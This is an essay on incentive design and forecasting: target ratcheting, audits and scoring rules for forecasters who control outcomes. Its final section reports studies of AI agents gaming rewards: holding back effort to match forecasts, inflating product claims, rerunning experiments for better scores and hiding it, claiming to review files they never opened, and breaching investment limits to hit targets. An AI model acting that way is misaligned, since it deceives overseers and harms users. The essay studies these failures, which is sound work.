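Bol and Lill (2015), in *Performance Target Revisions in Incentive Contracts*, argue that some employers and managers have an unwritten agreement of this kind. Employers look at past performance but don't build all of it into the next target, so managers keep some of what they gained. The researchers studied a cooperative of banks in which each bank has its own board, which sets the manager's targets. The magazine Strategic Finance reports their figures for profit targets:

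| | Low trust | High trust |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the gap between result and target that goes into the next target | 60% | 27% |
| Performance after meeting the annual target, compared with the previous quarter | 87% | 102% |

A sales manager who beat a target of 100 by 20 units would get a new target of 112 from a low-trust board and about 105 from a high-trust one. In Weitzman's ratcheting model, a manager who expects to stay indefinitely and discounts future pay at 10% a year would keep 14% of the bonus on an extra sale under the low-trust board and 27% under the high-trust one. Even 27% is a weak incentive, yet managers with high trust kept working. They may not look far ahead, as seemed true of CCU's salespeople, or they may expect the board to consider why they did well. A fair board would leave the target at 100 if the 20 extra sales came from a strike at a competitor.

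The banks didn't assign trust at random. A board may trust a manager because that manager has never slackened after meeting a target, in which case the effort led to the trust. A dishonest manager can also exploit trust by attributing every good year to luck. A board that believes this will never raise the target, and it can't easily check whether the claim is true.

A written commitment depends less on personal relationships. CCU put its new goal formula into its salespeople's labour contracts, and Bojilov and colleagues report that staff regarded the change as permanent. Staff had good reason to think so, because another part of the company had used the formula since 2014. Jensen suggests fixing the whole pay schedule several years ahead, including any planned increases in what managers must deliver.

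A fixed target is hard to keep when conditions change. If a new product doubles demand, a fixed target of 100 leaves the company paying large bonuses for ordinary work. If the market collapses, managers may threaten to leave unless the company lowers the target. Jensen warns that changing the target under either kind of pressure teaches people to expect more changes, and a company that has broken one promise will have trouble getting people to believe another.

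### Getting the forecast from somebody else

The simplest way to stop managers from skewing a forecast is to get it from someone who won't have to deliver the result. An outside forecaster gains nothing from an easy target and can't pull orders forward to make the forecast come true. But outsiders usually know less, as head office did when it guessed 100 units.

Reference class forecasting partly overcomes this by using the record of similar past projects instead of anyone's opinion of the current one. Suppose promoters estimate that a railway will cost $100 million. The forecaster finds ten comparable railways and divides each one's final cost by its original estimate:

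0.95, 1.05, 1.10, 1.20, 1.30, 1.35, 1.45, 1.60, 1.80, 2.20

Half of these projects cost no more than 1.3 times their estimate, and eight out of ten cost no more than 1.6 times. For a project estimated at $100 million, a government that wants about an 80% chance of staying within budget should therefore set aside $160 million. The forecaster doesn't need to know whether earlier promoters were lying or optimistic, because the ratios include overruns from both causes.

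It is harder to tell whether this saves money. Flyvbjerg and colleagues found an average overrun of 28%. If planners had added 28% to every estimate in that study, the average overrun would have been zero, but every railway and road would have cost just as much to build. A fall in overruns after a government adopts the method may therefore mean only that its budgets are bigger. The better test is whether final bills fall compared with similar projects elsewhere, or whether the government stops approving projects that aren't worth their true cost.

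Bigger budgets could raise costs, because contractors who know the government has $160 million available have less reason to finish for $130 million. It therefore makes sense to keep the extra money in a central reserve.

Promoters can game this method too. If they know that the government adds 28%, they can estimate $78 million and end up with a budget of about $100 million. The past ratios then no longer apply, because promoters have changed how they make estimates. They can also argue for a favorable comparison group, or claim that their project is unlike anything before it. Sometimes they will be right, and a new technology may have no useful record.

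Outside forecasters may also have a stake in the decision. Wüthrich, York and Parkes give the example of a climate scientist with ties to construction companies, who might exaggerate the risk of extreme weather to encourage spending on flood barriers. They studied how far payments for accuracy can limit such manipulation. This depends partly on how strongly the decision responds to the forecast, how much the forecaster stands to gain from the decision and how much money is available to pay for accuracy. If a consultant can earn $500 for an accurate forecast and $10,000 in later work if the project goes ahead, the $500 will do little to discourage a forecast that favours the project.

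A separate forecaster also does not stop people from manipulating results. If head office turns the outside estimate into a target, the sales manager has just as much reason to pull three orders forward from January.

### Checking the results

An audit checks reported results against evidence such as contracts, stock and payments. It can block false reporting, because an invented sale has no real customer and a backdated contract may leave traces of its true date. It is less useful against other kinds of gaming. A real December order looks the same whether the manager won new business or brought the order forward from January, although many returns or weak January sales may reveal the difference. Auditors also can't find a forecast that the manager kept in their head, or sales that the manager never tried to make.

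Even simple checks can work if people can't predict them. Managers at the drug company sometimes rang or visited doctors and pharmacies to confirm that salespeople had called on them. If managers checked 5% of reported visits at random, someone who invented one visit would have a 95% chance of not being caught, but someone who invented 20 would have only a 36% chance of not being caught for any of them. Whether that deters anyone depends on the penalty, and Soviet managers often had little to fear even after investigators had proved fraud.

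People under audit also know what auditors look for. Jensen mentions managers who shipped fruit baskets that weighed exactly as much as their product and recorded them as sales. An auditor who compared the shipping weights with the invoices would have found nothing wrong.

The Korean unit of Lernout & Hauspie went to much more trouble. It sold its customers' unpaid bills to banks, which made it look as though real sales were bringing in cash. Secret letters let the banks take the money back if the customers didn't pay, so the cash was really a loan. When auditors then asked why so many other bills were overdue, the unit arranged for third parties to take over the contracts, helped them borrow from banks and had them use the money to pay the bills.

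The auditors might have done better to look at the timing of the deals, though their question was sensible and the evidence they received looked good. In one quarter of 2000, the unit booked 90% of its revenue through 30 deals in the last nine days, and it later had to cancel 21 of them. Most of those customers were tiny start-ups that couldn't afford what they had supposedly bought. Confirming sales with customers and banks is normally a good check, but some of them had helped with this scheme, as buyers often did in Soviet plan fraud.

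Auditors may also have reasons not to look very hard. Suppose an accounting firm earns $1 million a year from a client and will lose the client if it refuses to approve the accounts. If approving them carries a 10% risk of a $5 million penalty, the expected cost is only $500,000, and a firm that cares only about money will sign. Informix and its auditor paid $142 million to settle lawsuits over the company's overstated earnings. The settlement shows that such penalties can be large, though it doesn't prove that the auditor knew about the fraud.

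The conflict can be worse for people inside the company, whose bonuses and careers may depend on the same profit figure. James Bingham, an assistant treasurer at Xerox, claimed in a lawsuit that the company fired him for trying to correct its accounts. He said he had earlier helped to improve the accounts with "creative accounting". Xerox called his claims baseless for months, then admitted misapplying accounting rules. Among other things, it had used a $100 million reserve to cover unrelated expenses, a practice Bingham had criticised. At Lucent, the former head of North American sales claimed that the chief executive forced her to retire after she warned him that growth projections were too high.

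Both accounts come from people who were suing their former employers, but the incentive they describe is easy to understand. A company that wants honest checks should not let the checkers' pay depend on the result, or let managers choose or dismiss the people who check their figures. Russia's statistical office lacked that protection when Ryazan's party chief made it call off its investigation.

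## Paying for accuracy when the forecaster controls the outcome

Paying the sales manager for accuracy is riskier than paying an outside forecaster, who can't easily change the sales figures. Statisticians have a well-developed theory of how to reward accurate forecasts, but most of it assumes that the forecaster is an outsider.

### How scoring rules reward honesty

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number. It is proper if forecasters score best on average by stating what they believe. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2004) calls it strictly proper if every other forecast scores worse on average.

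The most familiar example is squared error, which Brier proposed in 1950. Suppose a forecaster believes there is a 60% chance of rain, and count rain as 1 and no rain as 0. A forecast of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 if it rains and 0.36 if it doesn't, which averages 0.24. Forecasting 0.8 instead would raise the average to 0.28. If p is the true chance of rain, the general formula is

average squared error = (forecast − p)² + p(1 − p)

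An honest forecast reduces the first part to zero. The second part measures how uncertain the rain is, which the forecaster can't change. Forecasts of quantities work the same way, with the variance of the outcome as the second part.

Someone who controls the outcome can also reduce the second part, by making the result more predictable. The theory usually assumes this can't happen. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) traces an explicit statement of the assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy.

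### What happens when the forecaster does the work

Suppose a repair job is equally likely to take 8 or 12 hours at full speed, and the worker loses points equal to the squared error of their forecast. An honest forecast of 10 hours is always off by two hours, so it loses 4 points. If the worker instead forecasts 12 hours and stretches every 8-hour job to 12, the forecast is always right and loses no points, but jobs take two hours longer on average.

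Even a worker who has honestly forecast 10 hours gains by delaying the jobs that would take 8. Stretching them to 10 hours removes the error on half of all jobs, which cuts the average loss from 4 points to 2.

The problem can be worse when a job either succeeds or fails. If the job has a 60% chance of success, an honest forecast has an average squared error of 0.24, as with the rain. A worker who forecasts certain failure and then makes the job fail has an error of zero. Forecasting certain success and then ensuring it would score just as well, but ensuring success is usually much harder.

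A different proper scoring rule won't solve this. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (Boutilier, 2011) sets out the standard result that an honest forecaster's average score is a convex function of the probabilities. For a yes-or-no event under a strictly proper rule, this means that at least one of the two certain outcomes always scores better than any uncertain one. But the principal can choose which certain outcome scores higher, and this makes a remedy possible.

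### Paying for speed as well as accuracy

IBM faced a version of this problem in its internal IT projects, which used a system called Blue Sheet from 2009. Project managers forecast how much work each task needed. IBM scored both workers and managers using these forecasts and the actual completion times, and gave recognition to the top scorers.

Bacon, Chen and colleagues (2012), in *Predicting Your Own Effort*, looked for a better way to score such teams. In their model, the worker tells the manager something about the job, the manager submits a forecast, and the worker does the job. They wanted a scoring system to meet four conditions:

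- The worker shares what they know with the manager.
- The manager forecasts the average time the job would take at full effort.
- The worker finishes as quickly as possible, whatever the forecast was.
- The two can't raise their combined score by agreeing to do anything else.

A scoring rule can easily meet some of these conditions and fail the others. Suppose the worker gains two points for each hour in the forecast and loses one for each hour the job takes, while the manager loses the squared error of the forecast. Once the manager has submitted the forecast, the worker can raise their score only by finishing sooner. But a higher forecast also raises the worker's score, so a worker who knows that a job is easy has a reason not to tell the manager.

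The worker and manager can also collude. In the repair example, when the worker honestly forecasts 10 hours, the worker gains 10 points on average and the manager loses 4, for a combined total of 6. If they agree on a forecast of 12 and the worker always takes 12 hours, the worker gains 12 points and the manager loses nothing, so both are better off even though the job takes longer.

Bacon and colleagues solve this by adding a strong enough reward for finishing early. In one version of their rule, for jobs that take less than 20 hours, the score is

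C − 40x + 2xf − f²

where x is the time taken, f is the forecast and C is a constant. Both the worker and the manager can receive this score. Rearranging it shows what it rewards:

C − (40x − x²) − (x − f)²

The middle part is a penalty for time that rises up to 20 hours, and the last part is the squared error. Weitzman's formula has a similar structure, with pay for output and a smaller penalty for missing the forecast.

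Once the forecast is in, each extra hour changes the score by −40 + 2f. This is negative for any forecast below 20, so delay never pays. With C at zero, the repair job gives these scores:

| What the team does | 8-hour job | 12-hour job | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasts 10, works at full speed | −260 | −340 | **−300** |
| Forecasts 12, works at full speed | −272 | −336 | −304 |
| Forecasts 10, stretches easy jobs to 10 hours | −300 | −340 | −320 |
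| Forecasts 12, stretches easy jobs to 12 hours | −336 | −336 | −336 |

Padding and slowing down still produces a perfect forecast, but it now scores 36 points less on average than honesty. This works only if the reward for speed is large enough. If the rule deducted 20 points an hour instead of 40, the padded, slow job would score slightly better, averaging −96 against −100 for honesty.

IBM's existing system met none of the four conditions, and Bacon and colleagues found some evidence that workers and managers were colluding. They were cautious about this evidence because much of the data was self-reported. They hoped to pilot a new system, so the paper supports the rule with proofs and simulations, not workplace results.

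### Splitting jobs and revising forecasts

The constant C doesn't affect which strategy is best on a single job, but it matters when a worker does one job after another. If every score is negative, the worker can lose fewer points by doing fewer jobs. Setting C at 800 prevents this, because no score can then fall below zero.

Unfortunately, it also rewards splitting jobs. Suppose the repair consists of two halves that each take five hours on average. A worker who forecasts and completes them separately collects the 800 points twice. With the rest of the formula included, splitting raises the average score by 750 points, even if the worker learns nothing about the second half by finishing the first.

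Bacon and colleagues suggest using a smaller constant, C, for each part and paying a separate bonus when the whole job is finished. The worker then splits a job only if the first part is informative enough about the rest. Getting C right could be difficult. Suppose each half takes 4 or 6 hours. If the company wants workers to split the job when both halves always take the same time, but not when the two times are unrelated, C has to be between 49 and 50.

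They also found no satisfactory way to let a team revise its forecast as work progresses. If the company averages the scores of all the forecasts, the team can submit many just before finishing, when it knows the answer. If the company allows one forecast a day, the team may delay finishing to submit another accurate one.

### Paying for success as well as accuracy

The same idea works for yes-or-no tasks. Suppose a worker gets one point for success and loses the squared error of their forecast. A worker with a chance p of success who forecasts honestly scores, on average,

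p − p(1 − p) = p²

*On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) derives the same formula. Because p² rises with p, the worker always gains by making success more likely. An honest attempt with a 60% chance of success now scores 0.36, and deliberate failure still scores zero.

This depends on which accuracy score the principal uses. The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It equals the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to whatever happened, so a forecast of 60% scores −0.51 after a success and −0.92 after a failure. Adding one point for success doesn't always make an honest attempt worthwhile:

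| Chance of success | Squared error alone | Success point minus squared error | Success point plus logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.31 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | −0.07 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.57 |
| 100% | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With the logarithmic score, a worker needs about a 65% chance of success before an honest attempt beats certain failure. Awarding three points for success would lower this to about 13%, but no fixed award removes the problem completely. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) use the squared-error version to train language models. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, they prove that a combined reward works with bounded proper scoring rules if success earns enough points. With squared error, half a point isn't enough, because an honest attempt with a 40% chance of success would average −0.04.

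The combined reward still gives workers little reason to improve a project that will probably fail. Raising the chance of success from 10% to 20% adds only 0.03 to the average score, while raising it from 80% to 90% adds 0.17. A worker rewarded only for success would gain 0.1 in both cases. If workers can choose their tasks, they also have a reason to avoid difficult ones. A project with a 50% chance of earning the company $1,000 is worth more than one with a 90% chance of earning $400, but the worker scores an average of 0.25 on the first and 0.81 on the second.

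### When many forecasters could cause harm

Shi, Conitzer and Guo (2009) studied the general problem in *Prediction mechanisms that do not incentivize undesirable actions*. One of their examples is an internal prediction market where employees bet on whether their company will release a product successfully. Someone who has bet on failure can profit by sabotaging the release. Similarly, a public prediction market on terrorist attacks could reward people for carrying one out.

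"Prediction Mechanisms That Do Not Incentivize Undesirable Actions" calls a scoring system principal-aligned if it never rewards forecasters for actions that harm the principal, and identifies the proper scoring rules with this property. A simple example is a rule that gives one point for success and subtracts the squared error of the forecast, as long as the principal cares only about success.

Shi and colleagues found that, in the worst case, the cost of such systems relative to an ordinary one grows in proportion to the number of forecasters. Prediction markets show why this is plausible. In one common design, which Boutilier describes, each new forecaster pays the score earned by the previous forecast and collects the score earned by their own. These payments cancel out, so the company pays only for the final forecast. But if any of ten employees could sabotage a release, the company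 has to pay for a separate stake in the release's success for each of them.

### When being predictable is useful

Sometimes a principal wants people to become more predictable. Oka, Todo and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Own Action*, give the example of a service that pays people to photograph places and wants to know when they will do it. Each worker states the chance of working in the daytime or at night, sees the next day's weather, and then decides. The worker values the options as follows:

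| | Sunny (70% chance) | Cloudy (20%) | Rainy (10%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daytime | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Night | 0 | 5 | 8 |

With a strictly proper scoring rule worth up to 5 points, the worker does best to forecast a 90% chance of daytime work and go out at night only if it rains. If the rule is worth up to 10 points, the worker forecasts a 100% chance of daytime work and goes out during the day even if it rains, giving up 8 points of enjoyment to collect the full reward.

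Both forecasts are honest, because the worker does what they said they would. Oka and colleagues proved that every strictly proper scoring rule has this effect if the worker can work out the best plan and knows the chances of each kind of weather. They also proved that other rules don't always have it. The larger reward makes the forecast more accurate by making the worker ignore the weather. That may be worth paying for if the forecast helps a bus company decide how many buses to run, but not if the company would rather have workers respond to changing conditions.

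### When the forecast changes the outcome by itself

A forecaster can affect events without acting on them directly, if other people act on the forecast. Researchers call this performative prediction. For example, a forecast of high inflation may lead people to buy early, which pushes prices up.

*Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) models the case where a forecast pulls the true probability towards itself. Suppose there is a 60% chance of high inflation, and each percentage point the forecast rises above 60% raises that chance by 0.4 points. A forecast of 60% leaves the chance at 60% and has an average squared error of 0.24. A forecast of 80% raises the chance to 68%. That forecast is 12 points too high, but its average squared error is only 0.232 because high inflation has become more certain, so the forecaster does best by exaggerating.

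Forecasters who only try to match what happened last time would avoid this. One who began at 80% would see a true rate of 68% and forecast that next, then about 63% and 61%, and eventually settle at 60%. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) shows that several procedures like this lead to honest forecasts. They work because the forecaster ignores their own influence on the outcome. A self-interested person who has noticed that influence has no reason to follow these procedures.

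Oesterheld and colleagues also looked for scoring rules that would keep such a person honest. For yes-or-no forecasts, they found rules that bring the best forecast as close to the resulting probability as the principal likes, if there is a known limit on how strongly forecasts affect events. These rules are impractical because they must penalize errors at some probabilities enormously more than errors at others. With three or more possible outcomes, no proper scoring rule can achieve the same precision.

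Boeken and colleagues suggest scoring only the gap between the forecast and the true probability, leaving out the uncertainty. The principal never sees the true probability, but it can sometimes estimate the gap. In the repair example, head office could give two workers similar jobs, subtract the actual time from the forecast for each, and multiply the two errors together. With a forecast of 10 hours, each error is either +2 or −2, so the product is 4 half the time and −4 the other half. The average penalty is zero, and slowing down to 12 hours no longer lowers it. This works only if the two results are independent. A worker who did both jobs could finish an easy one in 8 hours and stretch the next to 12, and earn 4 points because the errors have opposite signs.

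### Forecasting what each decision would lead to

If a forecast affects the outcome only through somebody's decision, the principal can ask the forecaster what would happen under each option. For example, public health officials could ask how many people will catch a disease with social distancing and how many without it. Each answer can be correct whatever the officials decide.

The principal sees only what happens under the option it chooses. Suppose a product launch has a 60% chance of success with plan A and a 5% chance with plan B. An honest adviser whose company picks A has an average squared error of 0.24. An adviser who says that A has a 4% chance gets the company to pick B, and the error falls to about 0.05. Because the company never tries A, nobody finds out that it would probably have worked. Hudson (2024) describes this in *Joint Scoring Rules* as steering the principal towards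 more predictable actions.

Giving the adviser a stake in the result also helps here. If the adviser gets one point for success, minus the squared error of the forecast, honest advice scores 0.36 on average and recommending B scores less than 0.01. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer studied which rules make an expert honest about both the best action and its likely outcome. Boeken and colleagues found that a reward based on the principal's own gains can be combined with a strictly proper accuracy score, if the accuracy score is suitably scaled.

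That scale depends on how much better the best option is than the alternatives. Suppose the adviser receives 10% of the company's profit, and plan A would earn the company $100 more than plan B. Recommending A then gives the adviser $10 more in profit share. But if B is so predictable that recommending it would earn the adviser $15 more in accuracy pay, the adviser will recommend B.

Hudson proposes paying each of several forecasters only for doing better than the others. A more predictable plan then helps all of them equally, so nobody gains by steering the company towards it. But this assumes that forecasters can influence events only through their forecasts. In *safe predictive agents with joint scoring rules*, an online discussion of the idea, one commenter imagines an election that everyone expects a candidate, Bob, to win. A forecaster could bribe Bob to drop out, predict that his opponent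 will win, and beat the other forecasters.

### What the principal has to know

Under all these rules, the company doesn't have to trust the forecaster, but it does have to know about the forecaster's situation. For the repair rule, it has to know the longest time a job could reasonably take. The penalty of 40 points an hour is enough to discourage delay when the forecast is below 20 hours. If a job could take 25 hours and the team forecasts that, each extra hour the job takes adds 10 points to the team's score, so the rule rewards delay.

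The company also has to know how much workers dislike hurrying. Bacon and colleagues assume that workers are at least as willing to work at full speed as to go slowly, perhaps because of their ordinary pay and promotion prospects. If going slowly is worth 5 points an hour to a worker, the rule still works after a forecast of 10 hours, when the worker loses 20 points for each hour of delay, but fails after a forecast of 18 hours, when the worker loses only 4. The company can raise the penalty for time, but it needs a rough idea of how large the penalty must be.

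Workers' attitudes to risk can also affect what they forecast. Forecasting 12 hours instead of 10 and working at full speed lowers the average score by only 4 points, and it narrows the gap between the scores for easy and hard jobs from 80 points to 64. A cautious worker might accept the lower average to get the smaller gap, so it matters that the model assumes people care only about their average score.

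The company must also be able to tell whether a job is finished. In the model, workers can hide a finished job but can't pass off an unfinished one as complete. If they could, a worker who had forecast 10 hours could hand in a 12-hour job after 8 hours and gain 80 points. Paying for results removes the reason to work slowly but increases the reward for skipping work that nobody checks.

Finally, the principal has to know what else the forecaster stands to gain. Boutilier imagines a mayor who asks a weather forecaster whether to hold a ceremony in the park or hire a banquet hall. The forecaster may get a small kickback if the mayor hires the hall. If the mayor knows the kickback is $50, she can pay the forecaster $50 for choosing the park and add an ordinary accuracy score, so that only accuracy matters. If she pays $50 but the kickback is really $80, the forecaster still gains $30 by getting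 her to hire the hall. Boutilier shows that the mayor can limit the resulting harm if she knows roughly how large the kickback might be, but she can't generally guarantee an honest forecast.

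## What the human cases predict about AI agents

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to choose each step of a many-step task, which it carries out with tools such as a browser or a code editor. An online shop might ask an agent to speed up its website. The agent recommends a change, predicts that it will cut loading times by 30%, and then makes it. If the agent's developers reward it for how closely the result matches the prediction, the agent is in much the same position as the sales manager.

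An AI agent asked to forecast and then deliver a cut in an online shop's loading times could predict 20%, which it can almost always achieve, and stop work once it gets there. It could predict 30% and then measure loading times at four in the morning, when hardly anyone is shopping. It could also report a 30% cut without measuring anything.

The argument that training will produce this behaviour has four premises:

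1. The reward depends on how closely outcomes match what the agent recommended or forecast.
2. The agent influences both the recommendation and the outcome.
3. Training makes whatever scores well more common.
4. Overseers can't see the best outcome the agent could have achieved.

### How well the premises hold

Most current training doesn't reward models for matching their own forecasts. Reasoning models mostly earn points for giving the same answer as an answer key, and chatbots for giving replies that people prefer. The nearest thing is the calibration reward that Damani and colleagues used to train a model to answer a question and state its confidence. The model chooses both the answer and the confidence, and it loses points when the confidence is out of line with whether the answer was right. Developers of agents that do longer jobs may well want a similar reward, since users need to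 know how far to trust an agent's plan. Few developers seem to have chosen one yet, so for now the argument concerns a reward they might adopt.

How much an agent influences outcomes depends on its job. A shopping assistant can talk a customer into buying a television but can't change the television's resolution. An agent that writes code, places trades or sets wages controls much more of the result.

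The claim about training is partly arithmetic. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task many times, a grader scores each attempt, and the training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Say the grader deducts a point for each percentage point between prediction and result, and an agent doing its best will cut loading times by either 20% or 40%, with equal chances. Four attempts might go like this:

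| What the agent does | Prediction | Result | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does its best | 30% | 20% | −10 |
| Does its best | 30% | 40% | −10 |
| Stops at 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Stops at 20% | 20% | 20% | 0 |

One common training method compares each attempt with the group's average, which is −5 here. The attempts that stopped at 20% beat the average, so the training makes stopping early more likely, even if the model doesn't understand the scoring or plan anything. A manager has to think of a trick before using it, but training can reinforce a trick as long as it turns up in some attempts, even by accident.

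Training can also lead a model to take account of the grader itself, which researchers call reward-seeking. The human cases should fit a reward-seeking model better than one that has only picked up a habit and will repeat it, because a reward-seeking model can adapt to a new scoring rule, as a manager does to a new bonus plan.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in OpenAI's o3 model. They took early and late snapshots from a training run that included no safety training, and trained two copies of each on invented documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, they described the reverse. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could finish only by breaking a promise of honesty to its supervisor. The copies broke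 the promise this often:

| | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early snapshot | 40% | 24% |
| Late snapshot | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The late snapshot broke the promise in nearly 90% of cases before it saw any documents, so the biggest change came from documents about a grader that rewards honesty. Attention to the grader can therefore make a model either more honest or less honest, and the scoring rule matters more as training goes on.

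The researchers described both the grader's and the leaders' preferences because, if the documents had covered only the grader, a model might have inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing and followed the grader to please its users. They also tested harmless coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the late snapshots followed the grader's preferences more than the early ones did, while their choices in conflicts between other authorities changed little.

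This is good evidence that training can make a model more sensitive to what the grader rewards. It comes from one training run, mostly on coding tasks, and the snapshots tested lacked the safety training a released model gets. Højmark and colleagues also found that models sometimes recognise such a test and side with the user because they expect graders to reward that. A good result in a released model would therefore be hard to interpret.

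Overseers can see the best attainable outcome only if somebody has already achieved it. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye 2026), the research group Epoch AI gave two agents 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips each and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. Researchers had recently published one such method, which neither agent had seen. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain, after an adjustment for slower training, and Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no real gain. Without the human result, Epoch AI would have known only that Sol had slightly improved on the starting point. Few users who hire an agent to speed up a website have a comparable result to judge it against.

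### What to expect under different rewards

The human cases don't predict that AI agents will always aim low or always exaggerate. As with managers, the direction depends on what the reward follows:

| What the reward follows | Expected behaviour | Evidence from AI models |
|---|---|---|
| The match between forecast and outcome | Modest forecasts | Analogy only |
| The same, when the agent does the work | Results bent towards the forecast | Analogy, plus studies of agents chasing other targets |
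| Approval before anyone knows the outcome | Inflated claims | Direct test |
| The agent's own report of its results | False or flattering reports | Observed, but without comparing different rewards |
| Results that also raise later standards | Results held back | Analogy only |

Some jobs combine two of these. Suppose the shop rejects any plan that promises less than a 35% cut, and the agent earns 20 points if the shop accepts its plan, minus one for each percentage point between the prediction and the result. An honest prediction of 30% earns nothing because the shop rejects the plan. A prediction of 35% misses by 15 percentage points half the time and by 5 the other half, so it earns 10 points on average. The agent exaggerates for the same reason as a manager whose project has to clear a hurdle rate.

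### Advice that has to win approval

The prediction about inflated claims has the best evidence. Liang, Hu and colleagues (*RLHS*, 2025) trained chatbots to advise customers choosing among three products. The chatbot could see every product's features, but the customer had to ask about them. Another model simulated the customers, who bought a product or left, and then said which of two chatbots had served them better.

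The researchers trained some chatbots on ratings given straight after the conversation, and others on ratings given after the customer had found out, for example, whether the television had the resolution they needed. They measured the benefit to customers by scoring a purchase −1 if it lacked the required feature and no purchase 0. A suitable purchase scored the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid, so someone who paid $1,000 when $800 would have been enough scored 0.8.

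When chatbots were trained on immediate ratings, customers' satisfaction rose as training went on, but their actual benefit fell below zero, so on average they would have done better to buy nothing. One chatbot told a customer that two of three televisions had 8K resolution. None did, and the chatbot trained on later ratings said so.

The team then recruited 200 people and assigned them at random to chatbots trained in one way or the other:

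| | Immediate feedback | Feedback after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (from −1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regretted the decision | 64% | 23% |

A company that looked only at the first row would have thought the two chatbots equally good.

Only the timing of the feedback differed, so the comparison isolates the cause well. The models were small even for 2025, with seven or eight billion parameters. Participants chose from a fixed set of questions and read answers generated in advance. More capable models might exaggerate less, or do it more convincingly.

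The later ratings worked partly because the chatbot couldn't influence the outcomes. In training, a model simulated what would happen after each purchase, without using anything the chatbot had told the customer. Liang and colleagues show that this removes the reason to exaggerate, even if the simulation is sometimes wrong, because a false claim can't change the simulated outcome. With an agent that does the work itself, developers might wait for the real outcome instead of simulating it. That would also discourage exaggeration but would give the agent a reason to manipulate the result.

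### Agents that report on their own work

Both of Epoch AI's research agents, Fable 5 and Sol, reported better results than they had achieved. When their ideas didn't help, they repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best scores. If a useless method scores 50 on average and luck typically moves a run by two points either way, the best of ten runs will score about 53, which looks like progress. Fable 5 described its extra runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model. In their write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its extra runs only in passing, and Sol didn't mention its own at all.

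The agents' records show that both had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores, but Owen and Bye are unsure how much of this was deliberate cheating and how much was confusion. Each write-up also described its method at length and barely acknowledged the existing work behind it, which could mislead readers even if every sentence was true. Similarly, managers in one of the budget experiments disguised part of their pay and didn't think it dishonest.

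Agents also overstate simpler work. For *Frontier coding agents claim work they didn't do*, NolanSmyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked 12 leading agents to review collections of code or text files, then compared their final reports with logs of which files they had opened. In two-thirds of runs, the agent left some files unopened, and in about four-fifths of those, or roughly half of all runs, it didn't tell the user. Agents that overclaimed missed planted defects almost twice as often as agents that had opened everything. Letting an agent delegate to other agents got more files read but didn't stop the misleading reports.

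These studies show that agents misreport their work, but not that a reward for matching or for self-reported success caused it, because neither study compared agents trained under different rewards. An agent may also leave files unopened because it has lost track of a long list, and then write the kind of summary that usually follows a complete review.

Other studies from November 2026 are more reassuring. In *Social Influence Pressure on LLM Agents in Delegated Audit Judgment* (Wang, 2026), nine models estimated account balances for a fictional auditor. In one case, the client had set aside $850,000 to cover customers who might not pay, but the evidence supported $1.4 million. After the model gave its estimate, a partner in the audit firm, a colleague or the client's finance chief disputed it without offering new evidence. In some messages, the finance chief also hinted at a job for the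 auditor.

Over 6,480 trials, no model gave way significantly when the client asked for a lower estimate, and only two gave way to the partner. The job hint made models less likely to yield, and nearly all models reported the matter to someone senior. In earlier studies, human auditors mostly moved towards the client's position when their careers or income depended on it.

Wang's models had clear professional standards, and the job offer was for the auditor. Nothing in the experiment affected the model's own reward. The results suggest that models can follow an explicit norm under pressure better than many people do, but a model trained for months on a reward that favoured lower estimates might behave differently.

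In *Incentive-Responsive Agents*, Su (2026) told two models about incentives in their instructions. In 240 runs on 60 tasks with checkable results, this had no detectable effect on how often they succeeded. Giving them more computing power on the hardest tasks raised success from 60% to 100%. The experiment tested performance rather than honesty, and an agent has little to gain from a false claim that somebody will check. Su's mathematical model predicts that an agent rewarded for claiming success will always claim it if nobody checks. Soviet factories that reported unfinished work as finished had a similar incentive.

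### Bending results to reach a number

No study in the table above rewarded an agent for matching its own forecast. But several gave agents a target set by somebody else, and some of those agents broke rules to reach it.

Ling, Han and Wang (2026), in *When Helpful Agents Cause Financial Harm*, put eight models in charge of simulated economic decisions, such as managing investments or setting wages. Each decision came with a rule, such as a minimum wage or a limit on risky holdings. In 258 of the 828 cases, the agent had only a performance goal and nobody encouraged it to break the rule. The agent still broke the rule in 10.1% to 29.5% of its decisions, depending on the model.

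All eight models refused every time a user asked outright for a trade that would breach the investment limit. When they were given only a target return, two of them breached the limit in 92% and 94% of cases. Apparently, an agent can recognise a bad request and still make the same trade if it seems to be the way to meet a goal. Jensen's managers, who shipped unfinished machines to collect a bonus, might also have refused a direct order to waste the company's money.

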